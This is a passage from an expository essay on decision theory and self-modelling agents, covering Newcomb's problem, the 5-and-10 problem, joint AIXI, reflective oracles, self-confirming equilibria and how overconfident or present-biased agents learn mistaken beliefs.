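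In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box, or both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

In the toxoplasmosis problem, someone hands the agent a kitten, and petting it is worth 1. The agent may have a parasite that makes people like cats and also makes them ill, and the illness is worth −10. Petting the kitten doesn't cause the infection, but in Everitt and colleagues' version, 80% of infected people pet it, compared with 20% of healthy people.

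The table gives the value of each action if the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the closed box is full and a 50% chance that the agent itself is infected.

| Action | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Pet the kitten | −7 | −4 |
| Leave the kitten alone | −2 | −5 |

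Defenders of causal decision theory say that an action shouldn't change one's beliefs about things it can't affect. The money is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking one. Leaving the kitten alone can't cure an infection, so the evidential agent gives up a pleasure just to avoid bad news.

Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that if an action is more likely in some hidden states than in others, it is evidence about which state is real, and ignoring evidence is a mistake. They can also point out that people who take only the closed box usually end up rich. The evidential agent will take only the closed box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21% favoured taking one.

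Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much its followers gain. By that standard, the causal theory fails in Newcomb's problem and the evidential theory fails in the kitten example, so they accept neither as the final answer. They add that their formulas leave out the logical, non-causal link between two copies of a program.

The kitten example may be a weaker objection to the evidential rule than it looks. The figures of 80% and 20% describe people in general. If an agent follows the evidential rule and leaves the kitten alone whether or not it is infected, its restraint is not evidence about its health. An evidential agent that knew this about itself would expect the same chance of infection whether or not it petted the kitten, so it would pet it. If it relied on the general figures instead, it would make the same mistake as the trader, applying a pattern in other people's behaviour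 to a choice that it makes in a different way. But if the infection also affected how the agent reasoned, its choice would still be evidence about its health.

### Plans that depend on a prediction

In problems with more than one decision, these agents also have to predict their own later choices. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem can look inside the closed box before choosing. Once an evidential agent has seen the contents, its choice gives it no further evidence about them, so it will take both boxes. Because it can foresee this, it refuses to look, even though looking is free. In Everitt and colleagues' calculation, it assigns a value of $501,000 to looking and $990,000 to not looking.

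If the whole policy is evaluated as evidence, the agent seems to do better by looking and still taking only the closed box. That policy is also worth $990,000. But the agent wouldn't follow it, because once it had looked, taking both boxes would seem $1,000 better.

A causal agent doesn't mind whether it looks. But suppose that, before the predictor acts, it can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. It will sign, because the fine will make it take only the closed box later, and the predictor will foresee this. It expects $700,000 with the contract and $501,000 without it. Like Strotz's planners, it pays to restrict its later self. The evidential agent expects to take only the closed box anyway, so it has no use for the contract.

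### An agent that predicts its actions and observations together

The trader learned from someone else's actions, but an agent that uses one model to predict both its own actions and its observations can have trouble even when all the actions in its history are its own. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a version of AIXI that does this, called joint AIXI.

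The hypotheses in ordinary AIXI predict only observations. In joint AIXI, as in Meulemans and colleagues' agent, they generate the whole history, including the agent's own actions. A hypothesis therefore gains weight when it predicts those actions well, which changes what the agent expects to observe next. Wyeth and Hutter describe the result as a kind of evidential decision theory.

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on a very simple world, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and then observes the number it chose. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule because "the observation copies the action" is one of its hypotheses from the start. But they prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct next observation keeps falling below some fixed level less than 1. If that level were 90%, then after 100 such drops the agent would have given the full sequence of correct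 observations a probability of less than 0.003%. As the sequence gets longer, this probability goes to zero.

No computer program can generate such a sequence of actions. Joint AIXI has no hypothesis that contains only the copying rule, because each of its hypotheses must also predict the actions. A hypothesis with the wrong rule can therefore gain probability relative to one with the copying rule by predicting the actions better.

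Wyeth and Hutter also show that joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment on its list, whatever actions it takes, if its probabilities are normalized and the interaction goes on forever. Without normalization, the probabilities it gives to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1, because the interaction stops in some of its hypotheses. Normalization rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

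Together, the two results show that joint AIXI's mistake in the copying world is to keep giving some probability to the world ending, so that no further observation comes. If it gave a lasting share of probability to the wrong number instead, for example by expecting 0 to lead to 1, rescaling could not remove the error.

We still don't know how joint AIXI would behave in practice. The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, but joint AIXI would choose its own and might never produce a harmful sequence. Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case because the agent's way of choosing is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so it has no grain of truth about its own behaviour. They think the positive result probably won't extend to environments with randomness, but they haven't proved it. Even if the agent predicted well, that wouldn't show that it acts well.

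### How a proof can make an agent take less money

An agent can also choose badly even when everything it believes is true. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the rules of its world. Before choosing, it searches for a long time for a proof that taking the $5 would earn more than taking the $10. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof, and the $10 otherwise.

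This looks safe, since 10 is more than 5. But consider the following statement, S: "If the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0." The agent can prove S as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent will find it if it searches for long enough.
2. The proof shows that 5 earns more than 10, so the agent takes 5.
3. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
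4. The agent doesn't take 10. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this much by examining its own program.
6. By Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove this can also prove S. So S has a proof.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.

In step 4, the ordinary meaning of "if" differs from its logical meaning. We want to know what would happen if the agent took the $10, but the logical statement is true simply because the agent won't take it. The agent gets exactly the $5 it predicted. Thinking longer doesn't help, because a longer search lets it find the proof.

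The first step needs care because a statement can be provable even if the agent's particular search never finds the proof, as one contributor notes in an online discussion titled *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*. The order of the search matters too. *Embedded Agency* describes its agent as biased because it takes 10 only by default. An agent that looks for any proof comparing the two bills, and tries short proofs first, will quickly prove that 5 earns 5 and 10 earns 10. But in a more complicated world, that proof gets longer while the misleading one stays about as short, so the agent may find the misleading one first.

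Someone could also exploit the weakness. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev constructs an agent that receives a valid but misleading proof from a malicious program, checks it, and makes the wrong choice.

*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) explains that an agent is at risk when it compares the action it takes with one it doesn't take. An agent that only has to prove that its chosen action will reach a goal, like the cautious robot that had trouble approving its successor, avoids the trap because its proof is about something it really does. But an agent that abandons a fallback option only when it can prove that another option is better is still at risk. It may prove an absurd claim about the fallback and then make that claim true by choosing the other option.

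### Taking a random action now and then

Agents that use probabilities have a similar problem. If an agent is certain that it will take 5, it can't calculate what to expect given that it takes 10, because this would mean dividing by zero. Giving 10 a tiny probability makes the calculation possible, but the answer can still be unreasonable. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always goes left and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, so it keeps going left, even if the path on the right is better.

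A stronger repair, which could also cure the swimmer's self-doubt, is to make the agent take every action occasionally. It will then sometimes take the $10 bill and see that it gets $10. The agent must not be able to predict these occasions, or it may treat them as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

An agent that learns from its own random actions can be misled, because a rare, unpredictable action can have different results from the same action taken regularly. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its program and wants to hire someone who won't steal. A random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee it or may dismiss it as a one-off. The agent would learn from such thefts that stealing benefits it. If it then adopted stealing as a policy, the interviewer would see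 this in its program and refuse to hire it.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the equivalent repair, called the chicken rule, for agents that reason by proof. If an agent proves it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. This blocks the argument above at step 2, because if the agent could prove that it would take 5, it would take 10 instead. If its axioms are consistent, it never finds such a proof and never has to act on the rule.

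But refusing to obey such proofs doesn't solve every problem of this kind. In *Pitfalls with Proofs*, a robot can swim across a river, which is worth 0, or cross a bridge, which is worth 1. A troll under the bridge can read the robot's program and will blow up the bridge if the robot crosses because its reasoning is inconsistent. Suppose the robot could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. If it crossed anyway, its reasoning would be inconsistent, so the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof of the explosion would therefore make the explosion follow from crossing, and by Löb's theorem the robot can prove that it does. So the robot swims, even if the bridge would have been safe.

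*Troll Bridge* compares this with an older version of the kitten problem, in which a medical condition makes people smoke and also causes cancer. In both, the agent avoids a harmless action because taking it would be a sign of an internal fault.

### Reflective oracles

Another approach is to let the agent consult a reflective oracle, the imaginary device that can predict even the programs that consult it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses one to define agents that follow causal decision theory. Such an agent can insert each possible action into its model of the world and work out what would follow. It finds that taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 10, even if it is certain to take 10. Its world can also contain other agents, which it treats as part of the environment.

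This method solves the problem with the two bills, but a causal agent still defects against its own copy. The method also assumes that the agent knows where in the world to insert its action. *Embedded Agency* argues that most of the difficulty is in separating the agent from the rest of the world. Someone who designs the problem from outside can easily draw that line, but the agent can't observe it from inside.

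Wyeth and colleagues also object that it is hard to justify assuming that all the agents use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles are possible, and they can give different answers about what an agent will do. Wyeth and Hutter still consider an AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach, since its hypotheses include its own behaviour and a computer can approximate the agent. They think its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

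An evidential agent choosing between 5 and 10 can take the 5 even when it has an oracle to consult. If the oracle predicts that the agent will certainly take 5, taking 10 has a probability of zero, so any answer about what would happen if it did counts as correct. The oracle may then answer that 10 would earn nothing, so the agent takes 5, and the prediction comes true. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* points out that this outcome is extremely unstable, because the oracle would have to give the right answer if the agent had any chance of taking 10.

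The post therefore proposes an oracle whose answers must be the limit of a sequence of slightly imperfect oracles, where every action has some chance of happening. It proves that an evidential agent with this oracle takes 10. Unlike random exploration, this approach doesn't require the agent to make actual mistakes.

A later comment on the post describes a serious problem for plans with more than one step. Suppose an agent first chooses between stopping, which is worth 0, and continuing. If it continues, it chooses between 0.5 and 1. The agent can get stuck continuing and then taking 0.5, because at the second step it believes that if it were going to take 1, it would have stopped at the first. The agent would never actually stop, but slightly imperfect versions of it can be more likely to stop when their second choice is 1, and that is enough to make it take 0.5.

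## When experience corrects these errors and when it does not

An agent that always takes the $5 bill never sees what the $10 bill would have earned it. Many of the errors described so far can last for the same reason, while others disappear after a few bad results. Whether an error lasts depends on whether the agent's behaviour produces evidence against it and whether the agent can interpret that evidence correctly.

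### What a grain of truth guarantees

The main positive result comes from game theory. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who meet repeatedly, know their own payoffs, and use Bayesian reasoning to learn how their opponents play. If each player assigns some positive probability to the opponent's real strategy (a "grain of truth"), each player eventually predicts the future of the game accurately.

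Suppose an agent learning about its environment starts by giving the true environment a probability of 1 in 1,000. Its prediction is a weighted average over all its hypotheses, so the probability it gives to any sequence of observations is at least a thousandth of the true probability. If the true environment gave every observation 1.1 times the probability that the agent gave it, then after 73 steps the true probability of the sequence would be more than 1,000 times the agent's, which is impossible. The agent's predictions therefore can't stay that much worse than the truth, whatever its other hypotheses are.

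Meulemans and colleagues note that the guarantee holds even when the future differs from the past, as long as one of the agent's hypotheses describes the change. Their agent also has hypotheses about itself and learns to predict its own actions. Some learners don't need a grain of truth. Someone who thinks every bias of a coin is equally likely gives zero probability to a bias of exactly 30%, but will still learn to predict a coin with that bias.

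The guarantee covers only the history that the agent actually produces. If two hypotheses agree about life on the island but disagree about the sea, they give the same probability to everything a swimmer sees from the beach. Bayesian reasoning changes their relative weights only when they give different probabilities to what the swimmer sees, so the swimmer can't learn which one is right by watching from the beach, however long they watch.

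### The jump that is never made

Suppose a swimmer knows that it will swim if it jumps, and that a boat will pick it up if it fails to cross. It thinks the sea is either easy, with a 90% chance of crossing, or hard, with a 40% chance. As before, crossing is worth 1, failing 0 and staying 0.5, and each day the swimmer chooses the option that looks best for that day. It should jump if it thinks the chance of an easy sea is above 20%.

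If the swimmer starts out 75% sure that the sea is easy, it values jumping at 0.775 and jumps. A success multiplies the odds of an easy sea by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and a failure divides them by 6. If the sea is really hard, the swimmer has a few bad days because it overrated the sea, but the failures soon lower the odds and it stops jumping.

A swimmer that starts out only 15% sure of an easy sea values jumping at 0.475 and stays. If the sea is in fact easy, staying loses it 0.4 a day for as long as it lives, and because it never jumps, it never sees anything that contradicts its belief. Experience can also create this error. In an easy sea, the more optimistic swimmer has a 1% chance of failing on its first two jumps. After those failures, it would put the chance of an easy sea at about 8% and never jump again.

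*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) describes the same asymmetry in economic policy. In one of its examples, a ruler takes all four units of a farmer's corn in wartime and one unit in peacetime, and war comes half the time. The farmer plants because he keeps 1.5 units on average, while eating the seed would give him only 1. An adviser notices that high taxes raise 4 units and low taxes raise 1, and recommends high taxes every year. The farmer then stops planting, revenue falls to zero, and the ruler learns that the advice was bad.

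Their opposite example involves two countries that grant monopolies to a foreign investor. Each unit of investment produces a total benefit of 3 under a monopoly, and would produce 4 under competition. Occasionally one country refuses to grant a monopoly, and the investor moves everything to the other. An international agency that studies these episodes will conclude that competition drives investment away. But if both countries insisted on competition, the investor would have nowhere better to go and would stay in both. The agency only has data on one country refusing at a time, which is too small a departure from the usual policy to show this, so the data strengthen its false belief.

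### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Learning can stop before it reaches the truth. Economists call one such case a self-confirming equilibrium (Fudenberg and Levine 1993). Each player's strategy is a best reply to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about every situation that arises in play but may be wrong about others. The pessimistic swimmer fits this description if we treat the sea as the other player.

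Kalai and Lehrer define a closely related idea in *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games*. Players are in a subjective equilibrium if each player's strategy is a best reply to their beliefs, and those beliefs give every course of play its true probability. New data can then only reinforce the beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer also prove that if everyone can see every move, the players behave approximately as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where each strategy is a best reply to the strategies the others actually use.

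That result may not hold for the swimmer. In a Nash equilibrium, an opponent's reaction to a move that nobody makes can be almost anything, so a player's false belief about it need not change the observed play. But what happens after a jump into the sea is a fact. Fudenberg and Levine point out that when players must also learn how nature behaves, even a two-player game can settle on an outcome that isn't a Nash equilibrium.

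Meulemans and colleagues extend the idea to agents that predict themselves. In their subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its beliefs about a universe that includes the agent. It may believe that its choices are linked to those of similar agents. The researchers prove that their agents approach such an equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give the true universe some probability. So a self-model can also be accurate about everything the agent does but wrong about what it would do in situations it doesn't encounter.

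All of these agents correctly predict what they observe, but other agents can't, because every hypothesis they consider is false. In 2016 Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined Berk–Nash equilibrium for such agents. In this equilibrium, the agent acts as well as it can given its belief, and it believes whichever of its hypotheses best predicts what it observes when it acts that way. The best hypothesis is the one that gives the highest average log-probability to what happens.

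Suppose the swimmer still considers only the 90% and 40% seas, but the true chance of crossing is 60%. Jumping is worth 0.6, so the swimmer should jump every day. But six successes and four failures fit the 40% sea better than the 90% sea, and each jump lowers the odds of the 90% sea by about a fifth on average. The swimmer starts out correctly choosing to jump, but experience eventually convinces it that the sea is hard, and it wrongly stops.

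### How much experimentation is enough

A swimmer that cares about the future has a reason to test its pessimism. The swimmer that thinks there is a 15% chance of an easy sea expects to lose 0.025 by jumping today. If it succeeds, it will become more optimistic and jump again tomorrow, and if it succeeds twice, it will jump on the third day too. On average, the later jumps add 0.020 on the second day and 0.035 on the third. Together these gains exceed the first day's loss, so a swimmer that plans three days ahead will jump.

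Patience is better at correcting an agent's errors about its first departure from usual behaviour than its errors about what follows later departures. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, find that false beliefs are more likely to persist if testing them takes two or more departures. Their example is trial by river, in which a court decides a case by whether someone survives in the water. A single theft would test the belief that lightning strikes every thief, but testing the belief that rivers drown only the guilty takes a crime, which that belief discourages, and then an accusation.

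In laboratory games, too, people seem to lose a lot by not knowing what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Responders who reject an offer know what they are giving up. Proposers see only the response to the offer they made, so they may not know that a different offer would have earned them more. Fudenberg and Levine report that proposers unknowingly lose three to five times as much as responders knowingly give up. Subjects usually play only about ten rounds, which gives them little reason to experiment, so people with more practice may lose less.

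### A prior that makes every departure look fatal

Patience doesn't help an agent that expects permanent punishment for experimenting. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI can be such an agent, even though its list of hypotheses includes every computable world.

They start with any computable policy, such as always staying on the island. For each world on AIXI's list, one can describe a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. The length of a world's program, and therefore its weight, depends on the programming language. One can choose a language in which each twin's program is ten bits shorter than the original's, so the twin gets 1,024 times the weight.

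An AIXI with this prior thinks it would have roughly a 0.1% chance of escaping punishment if it jumped. Even if an unpunished jump led to the largest possible reward of 1 a day, the expected reward for jumping would be only about 0.001 a day, compared with 0.5 for staying. While the agent stays, every twin makes the same predictions as its original, so the weights remain at 1,024 to 1. AIXI therefore never leaves, even though it gives the true world some positive probability and its predictions about life on the island become accurate.

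The result shows that a grain of truth isn't enough for good decisions. This prior is contrived, though, and the result doesn't show that AIXI would behave this way in an ordinary programming language. Wyeth notes that the same difficulty affects any Bayesian agent that believes its environment may contain inescapable traps. A forced jump would refute the twins if the sea were safe, but the agent could not recover if one of the traps were real.

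### Blaming the world for one's own limits

The swimmers above were wrong about something they could in principle have learned. Some agents won't reconsider a particular belief, so they have to explain any disappointment by changing another. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studied this in agents who are overconfident about their own ability.

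In one version of their model, an agent's average output is

a + φ − L(e − φ)

where a is the agent's ability, φ is some fact about its circumstances, e is the action it chooses, and L is the loss from choosing an action that doesn't suit the circumstances. Suppose a manager has to decide how much work to delegate to a teammate. Both have a true quality of 10, and the right amount to delegate equals the teammate's quality. Each unit too much or too little loses 0.8. The manager could therefore produce 20, but she is certain that her own quality is 11.

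She begins with the right opinion of her teammate, delegates 10, expects 21 and gets 20. Since she won't doubt herself, she concludes that the teammate is worse than she thought. She then delegates less, which lowers output, and she blames the teammate for that too. The table is based on the assumption that she observes enough results to settle on a new opinion before each change in how much she delegates.

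| Changes so far | Her opinion of the teammate, and the amount she delegates | Output she expects | Output she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 9.4 | 20.4 | 19.6 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 20.0 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 17.5 | 17.2 |
| In the end | 5.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |

She stops when her expectations match her results. By then, an error of 1 about herself has led to an error of 5 about her teammate, which lowers output by 4 units. If she had been forced to keep delegating 10, her opinion of her teammate would have fallen only to 9.4 and output would have stayed at 20. Heidhues and colleagues call this self-defeating learning, because the agent does worse by acting on what it learns.

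The final position is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the agent's error is hard for it to detect. Heidhues and colleagues prove that once beliefs have settled, the random variation the agent perceives in its results has exactly the distribution it expects. The manager could discover her mistake by delegating 10 again. She would produce 20 instead of the 12 she expected, and if her own quality were 11, no single opinion of the teammate could explain both that result and her usual 16. But she doesn't want to try it, because she expects it to reduce output by 4.

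Underconfidence does much less damage. A manager who thinks her quality is 9 expects 19, gets 20, and decides that her teammate is better than she thought. She then delegates slightly too much, which lowers output. The lower output is evidence against her new opinion, so the error limits itself. The next table shows where managers who misjudge their own quality by 1 end up, for different losses per unit of misjudged delegation.

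| Loss per unit | Overconfident: error about teammate | Overconfident: lost output | Underconfident: error about teammate | Underconfident: lost output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The overconfident manager ends up further from the truth when mistakes do more harm, even though she has more reason to get the decision right. Her results are worse, so she has more to blame on her teammate.

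Overconfidence can also make people give up too early. Suppose the manager could leave for a job worth 18. At first she expects 21 if she stays, so she does. After changing her opinion eight times, she expects slightly less than 18 and leaves, although she could have produced 20 by delegating properly. She may then remain overconfident in her next job and blame new circumstances there.

Self-defeating learning occurs only in tasks where the best action depends on ability and circumstances in opposite ways, or depends much less on ability than on circumstances. Delegation is one such task, because a manager should delegate more if her teammate is good and less if she is good herself. Suppose instead that she only has to choose how hard to work, and that the right effort depends on the team's total quality. She will overrate herself by 1 and underrate her teammate by 1, so she will get the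 total right and choose the right effort.

*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports a test of this theory in which biased subjects formed increasingly mistaken beliefs. Letting them experiment and gather new information did not help, and in some cases it made matters worse. More exploration therefore does not reliably correct the mistakes of an agent with a fixed false belief about itself.

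### Explaining one's own behaviour

An agent can be wrong about its motives as well as its ability. The naive planners described earlier put off a report every week and never draw a conclusion from the delays. In *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025), the agent tries to explain such behaviour but rules out the possibility that it is present-biased.

Each day the agent gets an impression of how good some activity will be, combines it with a long-run belief, and acts. Later it remembers what it did but not the impression. It infers the impression from the action, assuming it acted from the motives it believes it has, and updates its long-run belief.

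Suppose a smoker's first cigarette of the day is really worth 10 to him on average, and each further one is worth 1 less. Every cigarette also does 6 units of harm later. He estimates the first one's worth by averaging his long-run belief with the day's impression, which is also 10 on a typical day. His present bias is β = 1/2, so he counts the harm as 3 and smokes 7 a day, stopping when the next would be worth only 3. But he believes he counts the harm in full, so he expects to smoke 4.

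Looking back, the smoker reasons that someone who counts the harm in full and smokes 7 a day must have judged the first cigarette to be worth 13. Since his long-run belief was 10, he concludes that the day's impression must have been 16. After many such days, he believes that the first cigarette is usually worth 16. He now averages this belief with a typical impression of 10, gets 13, and smokes 10 a day. He would predict the same number for a man who counts the harm in full and values the first cigarette at 16, so his smoking no longer surprises him.

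In the general formula, the long-run belief settles at

θ̃ = Θ + (β̃ − β)κ / (1 − l)

where Θ is the true average value, κ is the harm, β̃ is the bias the agent believes it has, and l is the weight it puts on its long-run belief when it judges a particular day. Here that gives 10 + (0.5 × 6)/0.5 = 16.

| Smoker | Cigarettes a day | Enjoyment minus all of the harm | Enjoyment minus half of the harm |
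|---|---|---|---|
| Has no present bias | 4 | 10 | 22 |
| Is biased and knows it | 7 | 7 | 28 |
| Is biased and denies it | 10 | −5 | 25 |

Denying the bias makes the smoker worse off both by the standard he would like to live by, which counts all of the harm, and by the standard he acts on, which counts half of it. Even counting only half the harm, he would want to smoke less if he knew how much he actually enjoyed smoking.

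In another version of the model, the agent knows how enjoyable smoking is but is unsure how harmful it is. With the same bias and weights, he ends up believing that smoking does a quarter of the harm it really does. Heidhues and colleagues also extend the model to agents who hold several false beliefs at once. They cite surveys in which smokers were more likely than ex-smokers to say that smoking helps them concentrate and that other activities are just as risky. People who held one of these beliefs also tended to hold the others, as the model predicts.

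### When misjudging oneself must do harm

Heidhues and colleagues prove that a false self-image always lowers welfare in what they call equi-directional problems, where a stronger impression today and a higher long-run belief change the best action in the same direction. Most decisions about how much of something to do are like this. For example, a smoker will smoke more if smoking seems more enjoyable, whether today or in general. An agent that does more than it expected looks for reasons to do more, finds them, and then does even more.

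The theorem holds whichever way the agent is wrong, so it also covers someone who wishes to be less patient than he is. It requires only that the two sets of motives would lead to different actions.

Decisions about when to do something can turn out differently. Suppose someone has to split a day's work between morning and afternoon. If he is unusually busy this morning, he should leave more for the afternoon. But if he is usually this busy, the afternoon will probably be busy too, so he should do more now.

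With β = 1/2, he gives his afternoon leisure half the weight he should and puts off too much work. Because he denies the bias, he concludes from the postponed work that his mornings are usually very busy. He therefore expects busy afternoons too, which in the simplest version of the model doubles the value he puts on afternoon leisure. This cancels the effect of the bias, so he divides his work exactly as someone without present bias would.

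The cancellation is exact if the value he puts on afternoon leisure rises in proportion to the value he thinks morning leisure usually has. If it rises more steeply, the same false belief could quadruple the value he puts on afternoon leisure, and he would work too much in the morning. Heidhues and colleagues show that the loss from overshooting like this can be arbitrarily large, so a false self-image can help in such problems, but not reliably.

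### Apparent sophistication

The smoker who denies his bias correctly predicts that he will smoke 10 cigarettes a day. Economists usually test whether people understand their present bias by checking whether they can predict their behaviour, so he would pass. Heidhues and colleagues call this apparent sophistication.

His error shows up when something changes. Suppose he learns that each cigarette does 8 units of harm instead of 6. He expects to cut down by 2 a day, because he thinks he counts the harm in full, but he cuts down by only 1. He is smoking one more a day than he expected, so he concludes that he enjoys smoking more than he thought. His belief about his enjoyment rises from 16 to 18, and he goes back to smoking 10 a day. With other numbers the news might have some lasting effect, but it would always be smaller than the immediate effect.

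Some evidence loosely fits this pattern. One study used smokers' long-run response to health information to estimate how much they value their own lives, and its average estimates ranged from $0.46 million to $2.44 million. Another used the risks that smokers accept at work and estimated $7.32 million. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that smokers partly offset health warnings by coming to believe that smoking has greater benefits, but they found no direct test of this.

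The error also shows up in new situations. Someone who has failed at several diets may have learned to predict how each one would go, but if he blames each failure on the cravings that particular diet caused, he will expect the next one to work. An agent that had learned its true β could apply that knowledge in any situation.

The best evidence for apparent sophistication comes from payday loans, which are small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. Allcott, Kim, Taubinsky and Zinman (2022) estimated both borrowers' present bias and the bias they believed they had, on a scale where lower numbers mean a stronger bias.

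| Borrowers | Estimated bias, β | Bias they believe they have, β̃ |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Experienced | 0.86 | 0.86 |

If borrowers learned the truth about themselves, β̃ would fall from 0.92 to 0.73 and β would stay at 0.73. If they instead learned to explain their borrowing by something else, such as unusually high expenses, their predictions would become accurate while β̃ stayed at 0.92. An economist who assumed that borrowers knew their own expenses would then wrongly estimate β at 0.92 as well. The actual estimates fit neither account exactly, but they are closer to the second, because the estimate of β rose by 0.13 while β̃ fell by only 0.06.

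The figures come from different groups of borrowers, whose bias may have differed from the start. Allcott and his co-authors also offer another explanation, that borrowers understood their bias all along and learned only how hard repayment would be. But experienced borrowers, like inexperienced ones, overestimated how much they would respond to a payment for borrowing less. Borrowers who understood their present bias should have predicted that response correctly. The error is what we would expect from borrowers who had only found another explanation for their past borrowing.

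## Telling the two errors apart and choosing a remedy

Suppose two swimmers both stay on the island. The first thinks that, once in the water, it has a 50% chance of swimming. The second is sure it would swim, but thinks a swimmer would get across only 40% of the time. In fact both would always swim, and the real chance of crossing is 90%. The first needs evidence about itself and the second needs evidence about the sea, but an onlooker sees the same behaviour from both. Their records of past predictions don't help either, because both correctly predict what happens each day on the island. To find out which mistake a swimmer is making, someone has to get it into the water, look inside its simulation, or watch it make other choices.

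### Two kinds of surprise

Suppose a fault throws the self-doubting swimmer into the sea, and it swims across. It had given swimming a probability of 0.5, and arriving after swimming a probability of 0.9, so it had given this course of events a probability of 0.45. A standard measure of surprise, called log-loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and an event with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of one bit. Logarithms turn products into sums, so

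−log₂ 0.45 = −log₂ 0.5 − log₂ 0.9, or 1.15 = 1 + 0.15

The swimmer's surprise at its own action is 1 bit, and its surprise at the sea is 0.15 bits. A longer history divides in the same way:

total surprise = Σₜ −log₂ π̂(aₜ | earlier turns) + Σₜ −log₂ μ̂(oₜ | earlier turns, aₜ)

This division is exact because log-loss, unlike the gap between predicted and realized value, has no joint term that could be attributed to either error.

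Even a swimmer with correct beliefs is sometimes surprised, because one swim in ten fails. The useful figure is therefore how much its surprise exceeds that of a perfect predictor. The table gives the surprise in bits after ten falls into the water, if the swimmer swims every time and arrives nine times.

| Swimmer | Surprise at its actions | Surprise at its observations |
|---|---|---|
| Right about both | 0 | 4.7 |
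| Doubts itself | 10 | 4.7 |
| Doubts the sea | 0 | 12.6 |

In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, Ortega and Braun (2008) write the average excess, or relative entropy, as a sum of action terms and observation terms.

The number of bits doesn't show how much reward an error loses. A delivery robot that is wrong about the colour of every wall may accumulate thousands of bits of surprise and still take the right corridor. Dividing surprise between actions and observations can also put an error in the wrong place. The model that learned from an expert who always opened the box with the prize picks a box at random and gives each choice a probability of 50%, which no predictor could improve on. When it finds the frog, which its self-delusion had ruled out, its surprise at the observation is infinite.

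All the excess surprise is therefore in the observations, even though Ortega and colleagues built the example so that the model is right about how often each box holds the prize and what it would find in each box given the prize's location. The model is wrong only about why it opened that box, so the surprise in the observations misleadingly suggests a faulty world-model. Ortega and Braun show that minimizing the total of the two kinds of surprise, averaged over the experts an agent might have to imitate, produces an agent with this fault. They correct the fault by having the agent learn only from the effects of its actions.

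An agent can also predict its actions perfectly and still be wrong about its motives, like the smoker with apparent sophistication. Detecting this error requires changing something and checking whether the predictions still hold. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies a similar standard to language models that explain their own answers, counting an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will answer related questions.

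Training an agent to predict its own record may not give it this kind of knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, further training on a model's own record taught it to make some narrow predictions about itself, but the improvement didn't carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour. The training also changed the behaviour the model was learning to predict.

### Replacing one part of the simulation

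Someone who can modify the agent's simulation can test this more directly by replacing its world-model with the real environment, or its self-model with its real policy, and seeing whether its choice changes. The table shows the value of jumping for four swimmers that stay on the island, where staying is worth 0.5. As before, each would really swim every time, and the real chance of crossing is 90%.

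| Beliefs | Own simulation | With the real sea | With the real policy | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p̂ = 0.5, q̂ = 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| p̂ = 1, q̂ = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| p̂ = 0.7, q̂ = 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
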